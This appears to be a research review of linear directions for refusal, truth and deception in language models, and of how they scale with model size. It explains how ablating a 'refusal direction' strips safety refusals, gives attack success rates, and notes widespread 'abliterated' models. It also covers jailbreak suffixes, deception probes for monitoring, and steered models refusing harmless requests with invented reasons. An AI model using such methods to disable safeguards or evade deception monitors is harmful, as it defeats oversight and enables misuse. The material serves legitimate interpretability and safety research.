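# Linear directions for refusal, truth and deception in language models of different sizes

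## What a direction is, and how probes, steering and model size are measured

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. As it runs, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which anyone with the model's weights can record or change. Researchers have found that some properties of the text, or of the reply the model is about to give, correspond to particular directions in the space of activations. Whether the model will refuse a request, whether a statement is true, and whether the model's answer is deceptive are three such properties that matter a lot for safety. A direction that tracks deception could be used to detect lies, and anyone with the weights can use a direction that controls refusal to switch refusals off.

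Nearly all of this work uses open models, whose developers publish the weights, and most of it uses models with one to seventy billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The largest open models now have about a trillion. Whether the findings apply to models of that size, or to the closed models that companies run on their own servers, depends on what happens to the directions as models grow.

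### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, meaning a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something and adds the result to the vector, so one running vector per token goes from the bottom of the network to the top, collecting additions on the way. That running vector is the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the work of one layer on token i as two steps:

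x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ (at the next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

The attention step, Attn, brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP step, a small ordinary neural network, processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

Each activation is identified by its layer and token position, and the choice of both matters. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran a model on a true statement and a false one, swapped single activations between the two runs, and looked for places where the swap changed whether the model labeled the statement true or false. In Meta's Llama 2 13B, one such place was the punctuation mark at the end of the statement. The activations there held information about the whole statement, although the mark has no meaning by itself.

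### A property as a direction

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that, in the vectors a small network assigns to words, subtracting "queen" from "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man". One vector seems to stand for gender. The modern version of this idea, the linear representation hypothesis, holds that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 612 papers that used the term by December 2025, 447 of them from that year.

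The hypothesis comes in a strong form (all features are directions) and a weak form (some are). The strong form is wrong because GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B place the days of the week around a circle. The weak form is hard to refute because a defender can say that any counterexample is not one of the features it covers. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to name the model, the location inside it, the feature and the dataset. Their survey includes an example of why the feature must be defined carefully. Probes on a network that had learned the board game Othello could tell black stones from white ones only 62 to 75% of the time. Accuracy rose to 99% when the experimenters changed the labels to "my stone" and "your stone".

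The survey also reports that most studies find the clearest directions in the middle layers. The mathematical arguments for expecting linear structure cover only the last layer, and nobody has explained the mismatch.

### Finding a direction and using it

The simplest recipe is the difference in means. For refusal, researchers run the model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, average the activations within each set, and subtract one average from the other:

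d = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the average activation over inputs that have the property, and μ₋ is the average over inputs that lack it. A real residual stream has thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the average is (3, 1) for harmful instructions and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then d = μ₊ − μ₋ = (2, 0), so the two averages differ only along the first coordinate. Dividing d by its length, 2, gives the unit vector r = (1, 0), which has the same direction as d but length 1.

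Now take a new activation, h = (2.5, 4). Its position along r is the dot product r·h = 1 × 2.5 + 0 × 4 = 2.5. The midpoint between the classes sits at 2, so h falls on the harmful side. A logistic probe turns that position into a probability:

p(h) = σ(w·(h − c)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The vector w holds the probe's weights, and c is the midpoint between the classes, here (2, 1). With w = d, the sum inside the brackets is 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 3 = 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73. The more common way to choose w is logistic regression, which adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible.

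Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model runs:

h′ = h + αr

With α = 2, h moves from (2.5, 4) to (4.5, 4). The same α moves the harmless average (1, 1) to the harmful average (3, 1). Arditi and colleagues set their strength this way, by adding the whole difference in means. Other strengths are possible, and whether a given α is large depends on the length of the activation vectors, which varies between models.

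Ablation removes the component along r:

h′ = h − (r·h)r

In the example, (2.5, 4) − 2.5 × (1, 0) = (0, 4). Both class averages become (0, 1), so the direction no longer carries information about the class. Arditi and colleagues steer at a single layer but ablate at every layer and token, because otherwise a later layer could add the component back.

In the toy example, ablation sets the first coordinate to 0, which is not close to either class. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of the direction that governs which language a model answers in, uses a gentler version that subtracts only the deviation from the overall average μ: h − ((h − μ)·r)r. With μ = (2, 1), the result is (2, 4), halfway between the classes. The study also adds a random vector of the same length as the steering vector, a control that every steering experiment needs. A random vector in 2,048 dimensions is almost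 perpendicular to r, so if it changes the output just as much, the experiment has shown only that disturbing the activations does damage.

### Reading a property and controlling behaviour

A probe shows that a property can be read from a model's activations, but not whether the rest of the network uses the direction the probe found to produce its output. Lee and colleagues call the first claim "formation" of a representation and the second "use", and complain that the literature conflates them.

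The toy example shows one way they can differ. Suppose that within each class the two coordinates each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5. The second coordinate of h = (2.5, 4) is 3 above average, and a harmless input with a second coordinate that high would typically have a first coordinate of 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5. That matches h, so h is an ordinary harmless input. Marks and Tegmark correct for the correlation by multiplying d by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, and they prove that logistic regression finds the same direction given unlimited data and classes that share one covariance. The new weights are about (2.67, −1.33), and the probe's output for h drops from 0.73 to 0.07.

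This w is the better classifier but the worse steering vector. Moving the harmless average along w until its first coordinate rises by 2 also lowers its second coordinate by 1, so the activation ends up at (3, 0) instead of the harmful average, (3, 1). If the second coordinate encodes the topic of the text, steering also changes the topic.

Two probes can classify statements about equally well and still differ in how strongly their directions steer a model. Marks and Tegmark trained truth probes on statements about cities, then used the probe directions to push Llama 2 towards treating false statements about Spanish vocabulary as true. On their scale, 0 means the intervention had no effect and 1 means the model labelled the false statements true as confidently as it labels real truths. In the 13B model, the logistic-regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference-in-means direction 0.77,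 though the two probes classified the vocabulary statements about equally well. In the 70B model the scores were 0.55 and 0.58. Two models are too few to show whether the gap shrinks with size, and the 70B scores were further apart, at 0.61 and 0.81, when the training data also included negated statements.

A direction can also steer a model without reliably classifying statements as true or false. Marks and Tegmark built a direction from text unrelated to facts by contrasting likely final words with unlikely ones. It classified truth worse than chance on some datasets, but scored 0.70 as a steering vector in the 13B model. The steering probably worked because truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 among the vocabulary statements.

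Later work has mostly widened the gap:

- Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, into many separate features and removed some of them. Features that a truth probe shared with the model's own computation flipped the output up to 27% of the time. Features that mattered only to the probe flipped it 6% of the time, and random ones 1%.
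- Ettorre (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a direction that separates real entities from invented ones perfectly. It sits at about 83 degrees to the direction that makes the model refuse, which is nearly a right angle. For output format (clean JSON code or text with markdown fencing) one direction did both jobs.
- *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), on medical questions, compared the probe's confidence on each question with how much steering helped there. The correlation was −0.002.
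- *Representation Without Control* (2026) looked at whether a past gain or loss has been settled or exists only on paper, a distinction that changes how people gamble. Gemma's activations carry it in readable form, and pushing along the direction did not reliably change the model's choices about risk.

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) partly fixes the weak steering of probe directions by first identifying the directions that most influence later layers and then confining the probe to those. Steering improved by a median of 118% in Gemma, 57% in Alibaba's Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama, while classification accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. This suggests that ordinary probes rely heavily on parts of the activation that have little effect on later layers, and that most of those parts can be excluded with little loss of accuracy. Because the improvement varied by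 model family, comparing model sizes across families can be misleading.

A direction's name may not describe exactly what the direction represents. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the 2024 blog post that preceded the paper by Arditi and colleagues, makes no claim about what the "refusal direction" represents; it could be "harm" or "danger". The post also cites harmfulness directions found earlier in the model Vicuna 13B, which still classified requests correctly after a jailbreak (a text that tricks a model into complying) had cut the refusal rate.

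### Scoring a detector

For a deception probe, AUROC is the chance that a random lie scores higher than a random honest answer. Suppose a probe gives three lies the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest answers the scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Of the nine pairs of a lie and an honest answer, the lie scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that tends to score honest answers higher than lies gets less than 0.5.

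AUROC needs no threshold, but a working detector needs one to decide which answers to flag. Balanced accuracy is measured at a chosen threshold. It is the mean of the true positive rate (the share of lies flagged) and the true negative rate (the share of honest answers passed). The probe's AUROC is 8/9 whatever the threshold, but its balanced accuracy varies. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags two of the three lies and passes two of the three honest answers, so balanced accuracy is 0.67. At 0.35 it flags all three lies and still passes two honest answers, so balanced accuracy is 0.83. At 0.95 it flags nothing, and balanced accuracy is 0.5.

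In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested one probe on models they had fine-tuned to lie. The median AUROC was 0.75 and the median balanced accuracy was 0.52. The probe's scores ranked lies above honest answers about three times out of four, but the threshold, set on ordinary replies to everyday instructions, was in the wrong place for these models. A reader who saw only the 0.52 would conclude that the activations held almost no information about lying.

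The third common figure is the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, which is the share of lies a probe catches when its threshold lets it flag only one honest answer in a hundred. It is the most relevant figure for monitoring, because lies are presumably rare. If 10 replies in 10,000 are lies, a 1% false positive rate means about 100 false alarms for at most 10 lies caught. It is also the easiest figure to get wrong. Estimating a 1% rate takes at least hundreds of honest examples, far more than the six scores above. Cooney and colleagues re-implemented a well-known deception probe that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025, and found that the released code set the threshold on individual tokens pooled across replies, although the method uses one score per reply. Correcting this lowered the true positive rate on one dataset from 96% to 73.2%.

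### Four meanings of "larger"

Model size usually means the total number of parameters. Ordinary models use all of them to process each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer holds many sub-networks and only a few of them run for any given token, so fewer parameters are active than the total. Qwen3.5 122B-A10B has 122 billion parameters in total and about 10 billion active per token, as its name indicates.

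Width, the number of coordinates in the residual stream, is the measure of model size most directly relevant to directions because it is the dimension of the space that contains them. It grows more slowly than the number of parameters. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) gives a width of 1,536 for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and 5,120 for the 14-billion-parameter version, which has about nine times as many parameters but is only a little over three times as wide. A mixture-of-experts model can add experts without widening the residual stream, because they all write to the same one.

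Capability is something else again. Cooney and colleagues plot their detectors against the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks, and some of their values show how loosely it follows size:

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 14 |
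| Qwen3 4B | 4 billion | 4 billion | 14 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 4 billion | 4 billion | 27 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 42 |
| Qwen3.5 122B-A10B | 122 billion | 10 billion | 42 |

One 4-billion-parameter model ties with Llama 3.3 70B on the index, and its successor at the same size scores nearly double. A trend against the index therefore partly reflects how recent the models are and how well their developers trained them. A trend against parameter count across model families mixes the effect of size with everything else that differs between developers. Among the models Arditi and colleagues studied, for example, Qwen and Yi learned to refuse through one kind of safety training and Gemma and Llama through another, and this difference could easily affect a refusal direction more than size does.

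Models within one family usually share an architecture and much of their training recipe, so a difference between the small and large ones is more likely to be due to size. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) uses Gemma 3 from 1 to 27 billion parameters for this reason. However, a single family provides few data points and a narrow range of sizes. No family runs from one billion to one trillion parameters, so any claim about that whole range must rely partly on comparisons across families.

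### Two expectations about growth

Larger models may represent abstract properties more cleanly. Marks and Tegmark suggest that small models represent surface features of a text, such as which words occur in it, and that larger models form more general concepts that apply across topics and text structures. If so, a single direction should be enough to represent an abstract property in a large model, and a probe trained on one dataset should work on others.

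Larger models may also spread a property over more dimensions. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for concept cones, sets of directions built from positive combinations of a few basis vectors, all of which control refusal. Within Qwen 2.5, the larger models appeared to support cones with more dimensions. They suggest this is because a wider stream has room for more distinct directions that do the same job. If so, ablating or monitoring one direction covers a smaller share of the behaviour as models grow. But directions don't have to be exactly perpendicular to be useful, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features a model can store linearly may be exponential in its number of neurons, so even small models may have enough room.

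The expectations are compatible. *Caught in the Act* (2025) trained linear classifiers to detect deceptive arguments and found that accuracy rose with model size. It then repeatedly removed the direction the classifier had used and trained a new classifier, until accuracy fell to chance. Probes on models below 3 billion parameters were very sensitive to these removals, while larger models had tens to hundreds of directions related to deception. Some of that count may only reflect width, since a wider residual stream has more dimensions to remove before accuracy falls to chance. These directions can be used to detect deception, but only steering or ablation can show how many of them control it.

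## A single refusal direction in models from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters

The claim that one direction controls refusal came out of a search for a "refusal circuit", the specific neurons and attention heads that lead a chat model to decline a harmful request. Andy Arditi, Oscar Obeso and their colleagues were working on this search in early 2024. They found a rough outline of a circuit but learned little from it, so they moved to a coarser question. They hypothesized that many different harmful requests produce the same feature in the residual stream, and that the model writes a refusal once that feature is present. In their blog post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, they predicted that erasing the feature should stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and that adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

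Arditi and colleagues tested both predictions on 13 open chat models and presented the results at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, later that year. The models came from five families:

| Family | Developer | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Alibaba | 1.8, 7, 14, 72 | Fine-tuning |
| Yi | 01.AI | 6, 34 | Fine-tuning |
| Gemma | Google | 2, 7 | Preference optimisation |
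| Llama 2 | Meta | 7, 13, 70 | Preference optimisation |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 8, 70 | Preference optimisation |

In fine-tuning, a model learns to refuse by imitating example answers. In preference optimisation, training pushes it towards answers that raters prefer.

### Choosing one direction among many

To find the refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful instructions from public safety test sets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests. In a chat model's input, a few fixed tokens follow each instruction to close the user's turn and open the model's. These tokens are the same for every request, so any difference between their activations must come from the instruction before them. At each of these tokens and at every layer, Arditi and colleagues computed the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless instructions. In Llama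 3 8B, five tokens and 32 layers give 160 candidate directions.

To choose among them, the team needed a quick measure of refusal that didn't require generating and judging whole answers. Refusals tend to start in the same few ways, for example with the "I" of "I cannot". So the team added up the probability P that the model gives to such openings as its first token, and put the sum on a log-odds scale:

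refusal metric = log(P / (1 − P))

The metric is 0 when P is one half. At −5, the openings have a combined probability of about 0.7%. Each candidate then got three scores on 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions that had played no part in the extraction:

- The bypass score is the average refusal metric on harmful instructions while the candidate is ablated. Lower is better.
- The induce score is the average refusal metric on harmless instructions while the candidate is added. It had to be above 0, which means that a refusal becomes the more likely opening.
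- The KL score measures how much ablation disturbs the model on harmless instructions, where nothing should change. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which compares the next-token probabilities before (p) and after (q) the ablation and is 0 when they are identical. It had to be below 0.1.

To illustrate that last limit, suppose a model gives one word a 90% probability and another 10%, and ablation changes the split to 72% and 28%. The divergence is 0.098, just under the limit.

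The team also excluded directions from the last fifth of the layers. Close to the output, a direction may only raise the probability of words like "I" and "sorry", so ablating it would suppress the usual wording of a refusal without affecting what causes the model to refuse. From the remaining candidates, the team chose the one with the lowest bypass score as the model's refusal direction.

The induce condition already favours directions that cause refusal when added, so one of the two main results, that adding the direction induces refusal, is a little less surprising than it looks. The blog post avoids this problem because the team chose the direction only for its ability to bypass refusal, and it still induced refusal on harmless requests.

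### Removing the direction and adding it

For the first test, the team took 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark that covers ten categories of misuse. They generated answers with and without ablation and scored each answer twice, once by checking for stock refusal phrases and once with Llama Guard 2, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Both scores are needed because the phrase check would count a useless answer as compliance if it contained no stock phrases.

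Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of these requests. Ablating the direction sharply reduced refusals and made unsafe answers common in both the smallest and the largest models.

The second test used harmless requests from Alpaca, which the models normally answer. Adding the direction at the one layer it came from made the models refuse, often with an invented reason. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list books about machine learning on the grounds that this could be harmful.

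Earlier work had already produced refusals by adding a direction. The blog post cites Andy Zou and colleagues, who added a harmfulness direction to Vicuna 13B and raised refusals of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points. The new result was switching refusal off in open-ended answers, which earlier steering had failed to do. One reason ablation succeeded is that harmless prompts have almost no component along the refusal direction, so setting that component to zero moves a harmful request's activations to about where those of a harmless request normally are. In the toy example of the previous section, by contrast, ablation moved activations to a point that was not close to either class.

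Many people outside research have since used the method. One of the project's supervisors counted about 5,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face whose names include "abliterated", which refers to an adaptation of the technique. Three of them had more than 100,000 downloads. He had thought publishing the method was harmless because anyone could already remove safety training cheaply by fine-tuning. He later wrote that he had been wrong about the demand, though he still guessed that jailbroken open models would have existed anyway.

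### The system prompt

The result was much weaker in one family when the models ran with their default system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. Arditi and colleagues made the ablation permanent in six models and tested them on 159 requests from HarmBench, another benchmark of harmful requests. These are the percentages that drew a harmful answer:

| Model | With the default system prompt | Without a system prompt |
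|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0 | 79.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4 | 62.9 |

Before the ablation, requests without a jailbreak succeeded less than 1% of the time on Llama 2 and less than 10% of the time on Qwen.

The difference between the two default prompts probably explains the gap. Qwen's only tells the model that it is a helpful assistant, while Llama 2's is a long paragraph that tells the model to be safe and to avoid harmful content. Ablation removes what safety training made the model do by default, but the model can still follow instructions, and in Llama 2's case one of the instructions is to refuse. If that is right, a model can come to refuse in at least two ways, and the direction controls only one of them.

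### Does the effect change with size?

The success rate clearly drops with size only between Llama 2 7B and 13B, which is weak evidence for an effect of size. With the system prompt, Llama 2's success rate falls from 22.6% at 7B to 6.9% at 13B and 4.4% at 70B. The first drop is real, and it also appears without the system prompt, where successes fall from 127 to 97 of 159 requests. The second is only from 11 successes to 7, which chance could easily produce, and without the system prompt successes go from 97 to 100. Qwen barely changes between 7B and 72B, with its success rate going from 79.2% to 78.0% with the default prompt and from 74.8% to 79.2% without one.

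The relative depth of the layer that supplied the best direction doesn't change consistently with model size either. In Qwen, this layer is a little over halfway up the network in the three smaller models and about three quarters of the way up in the 72B. In Llama 2, it is a little below halfway in the 7B, about two thirds of the way up in the 13B and about a quarter of the way up in the 70B. In Llama 3, Gemma and Yi, its relative depth is nearly the same in the smaller and larger models.

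Small differences in depth mean little because the choice of layer is noisy. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, ran their own search on two of the 13 models, using different prompts. They found the same layer and token for Llama 3 8B, but their best layer for Qwen 7B was a few layers lower.

The bypass scores vary more between families than within them. All four Qwen models score between about −4 and −5.5, and both Gemma models score below −12. The larger Yi model scores lower than the smaller one, while the larger Llama 3 model scores higher than the smaller one. Comparisons across families are risky because the metric depends on which opening words count as a refusal, and these words differ between families.

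The paper shows no consistent trend with size, but it is not a strong test for one. It includes more than two sizes only for Qwen and Llama 2, and only four of its 13 models have more than 14 billion parameters. The method may also slightly favour large models, because a network with 80 layers offers more candidate directions than one with 24. The paper does establish that a single direction was enough to switch refusal off and on in models up to 40 times larger than the smallest one.

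Arditi and colleagues also found that an adversarial suffix, a string of odd-looking text that makes a model comply when appended to a request, suppresses the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B, the smallest of the 13 models. They examined only one suffix in this one model, so the result doesn't show whether jailbreaks work the same way at 70 billion parameters.

### What "mediated by a single direction" means

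Refusal is "mediated" by a single direction in the sense that, across a broad set of harmful requests, it depends on the component of the model's activations along that direction. An experimenter can therefore turn refusal off or on by setting that component. It doesn't follow that refusal is one-dimensional inside the model, that the direction is unique, or that it represents refusal rather than some other property that leads to it.

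To compare different kinds of refusal, Joad and colleagues collected 11 sets of prompts that a model should or does decline for different reasons. Some were harmful. Others asked for something a language model can't do, assumed it had a body, or left out information it needed to answer. One set contained harmless questions that sound dangerous. The team computed a difference-in-means direction for each set in Gemma 2 9B and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. The safety-related directions were more similar to each other than to the rest.

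They then steered along each of the 11 directions on 200 test prompts. Stronger steering made the model refuse more of both the harmful and the harmless requests, in nearly the same proportions for every direction. The directions differed in the style of refusal. Some produced answers that cited a policy, and others produced requests for missing information or vague deflections.

Ablation had less uniform effects. Removing the safety direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, but the model still declined about 30 to 50% of the prompts in categories unrelated to safety. Removing a direction built from a mix of all 11 sets reduced refusal across all the categories.

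One simple explanation accounts for all three findings. Suppose each category's direction is the sum of a part shared by every category and an individual part, which is perpendicular to the shared part and to the other individual parts. If two directions have a cosine of 0.5, their shared and individual parts are equally long. Steering one unit along any direction then moves the activation 0.71 units along the shared part. If the shared part triggers refusal, every direction steers equally well, and the individual parts affect only the style.

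If an activation lies along the direction for, say, missing information, then by this arithmetic ablating the safety direction removes only half of its common part, so some refusals should survive. Averaging all 11 directions mostly cancels their individual parts and leaves something almost parallel to the common part, so removing that average should suppress all kinds of refusal. The real geometry is certainly messier, since the safety directions cluster together, but Joad and colleagues found a similar division by another method. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, and identified a core of features that many kinds of refusal share, plus a long tail of specialised ones.

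This qualifies Arditi and colleagues' 2024 claim without overturning it. They tested harmful requests, and on those the safety direction still has the effect they reported. Wollschläger and colleagues confirmed the other half of the result, that the difference-in-means direction induces refusal of harmless requests, in all of their models, although directions they found by optimisation did slightly better in most. They also found concept cones, which rule out the reading that only one direction can induce refusal.

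Later work suggests that a model's assessment of a request is separate from its tendency to refuse. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises a 2025 experiment by Zhao and colleagues, who extracted a harmfulness direction at the last token of the instruction and a refusal direction at the tokens after it. The two directions had separate effects on the model. Under some jailbreaks, the model stopped refusing but its activations still represented the request as harmful. A monitor that reads only the refusal direction would miss those cases.

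### Models that reason before they answer

At the end of the blog post, the team wrote that they were not certain the finding would hold for future chat models, which would be larger and might learn to refuse through different training. So far, there is more evidence for the concern about training than for the one about size.

The 13 original models all start their answer right after the prompt, so whatever determines a refusal must already be in the activations at the last few prompt tokens, which the method uses. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, often hundreds of words long, before it answers. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) examines four reasoning models. Three have 7 to 8 billion parameters and learned to reason from the output of a much larger model. The fourth is GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model whose safety training taught it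 to reason about safety policies before answering.

The team took 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts and generated five chains of thought for each, then five answers for each chain. They scored every answer from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (full compliance). In all four models, scores varied much less within a chain than across chains, so the prompt alone did not settle the outcome. In GPT-OSS-20B the average standard deviation within a chain was 0.003, so the reasoning text almost completely determined whether the model refused.

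In one of the smaller models, the first sentence of the chain was often enough to change the score. Two openings with nearly the same meaning led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 continuations each. The same sentences had broadly similar effects in a second model that learned from the same teacher model.

The team then extracted refusal directions as in 2024, from the final tokens of the prompt or from the average over the whole chain of thought. Ablation increased harmful compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in the original 13, and it noticeably damaged the models' general abilities. Size can't be the reason, because the largest of these models has 20 billion parameters and the same technique had worked on models of 34 to 72 billion. The more likely cause is that the refusal no longer forms at one point in the text. The model can move towards a refusal at each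 new sentence of the chain, and an ablated model can still read the earlier sentences because they stay in its context.

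## Whether refusal takes more dimensions in larger models

Arditi and colleagues found one direction per model that switches refusal off, in models of up to 72 billion parameters. Their method always returns a single direction, so it can't show whether other directions would also switch refusal off, or whether larger models have more of them. Two later studies compared sizes within one model family, and in both, refusal seems to be spread over more directions in the larger models. This evidence is thin, though, because refusal was already easier to switch off in the larger models of one family, and the results from the other disagree sharply with those from older models of the same size.

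### How a concept cone is found

Wollschläger and colleagues find a direction by gradient descent rather than by averaging activations. They start from a random vector and adjust it until ablating it makes the model answer harmful requests but leaves its answers to harmless ones almost unchanged, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests.

To look for a whole region of such directions, they search for n vectors b₁, …, bₙ at once. Each has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others. The cone contains every combination of them with no negative weights:

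r = λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

Combinations of the vectors with no negative weights fill a quarter of a plane in two dimensions, and a region shaped like the corner of a room in three. Negative weights are excluded because adding b₁ − b₂ would push the model towards refusal along b₁ and away from it along b₂. Ablating b₁ − b₂ would also remove nothing from a harmful request with equal components along b₁ and b₂, since its component along b₁ − b₂ is zero. The vectors have to be perpendicular because otherwise the search could return five near-copies of one direction.

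At each step of the search, the team draws random directions from the current cone and measures how far they are from meeting the three conditions. They do the same for the basis vectors, add the two errors, adjust the basis to reduce the total, and then make the vectors perpendicular again. They measure the basis vectors separately because these are the edges of the cone, which tend to stop working first.

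The team draws random directions evenly from all the unit-length directions in the cone. Choosing random weights that sum to 1 and rescaling the result to length 1 would be simpler, but in a two-dimensional cone it picks directions right beside an edge twice as often as directions in the middle. After the search, the team draws 256 directions from the finished cone, ablates each one separately, and records the attack success rate, roughly the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer.

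### The test across Qwen 2.5

Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal cones of up to five dimensions in all seven models they tested. Four of these are Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, which allows a comparison by size. At every size, the weakest sampled direction became clearly less effective as the cone gained dimensions. The decline was faster in the smaller models, so the team concludes that larger models "appear to support" higher-dimensional cones.

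A toy model shows why the weakest directions in a cone should become less effective as the cone gains dimensions, whatever the size of the language model. Suppose a harmful request gives the activation a component of 1 along each of the n basis vectors, and the language model refuses when the sum of these components is high enough. The sum starts at n, and ablating the direction exactly in the middle of the cone removes all of it. Ablating one basis vector, at the edge of the cone, removes only 1, which leaves half of the sum in a two-dimensional cone and 80% of it in a five-dimensional one. Whether ablating a basis vector still stops refusal depends on how far the sum must fall.

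The same toy model also fits the team's finding that nearly all directions, even in high-dimensional cones, induced refusal when added to harmless requests. Adding one unit of any basis vector raises the sum by 1, however many other basis vectors there are, so steering doesn't weaken at the edges of the cone as ablation does.

It also suggests a different reading of the size trend. If larger Qwen 2.5 models need a smaller push to stop refusing, they will support higher-dimensional cones even if refusal is no more spread out in them. The results for single directions point that way. These are the attack success rates on JailbreakBench, in percent:

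| Model | No intervention | Difference in means ablated | Optimised direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.4 | 53.1 | 53.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 8.4 | 68.5 | 67.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.1 | 69.2 | 69.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 4.9 | 76.2 | 75.7 |

A single direction has a larger effect in the 14B model than in the 1.5B model, so the effect of larger cones starts from a higher level and can fall further before they stop working. If refusal were harder to capture with one direction in larger models, the values in this column should decrease as model size increases.

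The measured dimension of a cone also depends on how well the search works. In Gemma 2 2B, the weakest directions deteriorated sharply at five dimensions. When Wollschläger and colleagues sampled several directions and kept the best one for each prompt, success rose with dimension up to four and then levelled off. This could mean that the model has no five-dimensional cone, or that the search failed to find one. They also acknowledge that they optimised every direction towards the same target answers, which could hide some mechanisms, and that other regions may also control refusal.

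### Several directions with one effect

In the toy model, refusal depends only on the sum, although five perpendicular directions can change that sum. Finding a cone therefore does not show that a model has several separate ways of refusing. Wollschläger and colleagues tested for this separately, first optimising a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction. They found that ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers. Directions that are perpendicular at one layer can still affect each other because later layers combine them.

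So they set a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer. Even under this standard, the search found several directions that control refusal, though the later ones were less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several of these together worked better than ablating fewer, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference-in-means direction. This is good evidence that refusal has several partly separate causes in a model of only 2 billion parameters. The team ran the combined test only on that model, so we can't tell from it whether the number of causes grows with size.

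Joad and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Their 11 directions differ in the activations but have nearly the same effect on behaviour in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. The team chose the harmful and harmless test prompts so that each unsteered model handled exactly half of each kind correctly. A direction that helped the model tell the two kinds apart would have raised the overall score, but the score stayed between 47.5% and 53.5% for every direction in every model.

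Some of this similarity comes from the strength of the steering. Most of the directions raised refusal rates to nearly 100%, which hides any differences between them. But the pattern also holds where refusal rates were lower. The direction for incomplete requests led Qwen 7B to refuse 50% of the harmful prompts and 47% of the harmless ones, and Llama 3 8B to refuse 65% and 70%.

All three models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and Joad and colleagues make no claim about models of 70 billion or more. They suggest that larger models may have richer or more redundant circuitry, which could give the directions different effects. If so, steering along some directions in a large model would separate harmful from harmless requests better than steering along others. Their experiment would detect this, but they have not run it on models that large.

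The number of directions found also depends on the method, even in a single small model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) studied a different kind of refusal in three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. The models were declining questions they couldn't answer, such as questions about events after their training data ends. Kazei did not test whether these refusals share a direction with refusals of harmful requests, so the results may not carry over.

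In Qwen3 1.7B, Kazei compared six candidates for the refusal direction. Four came from activations (three versions of a probe and the difference in means). Two came from the output (a sparse-autoencoder feature linked to the usual opening of a refusal, and a vector optimised to make such openings more likely). Cosine similarities were 0.33 to 0.59 among the first four, 0.64 between the last two, and only 0.09 to 0.27 between the two groups. Two random vectors in this model's 2,048-dimensional stream would have a cosine of about 0.02, so the groups are weakly related.

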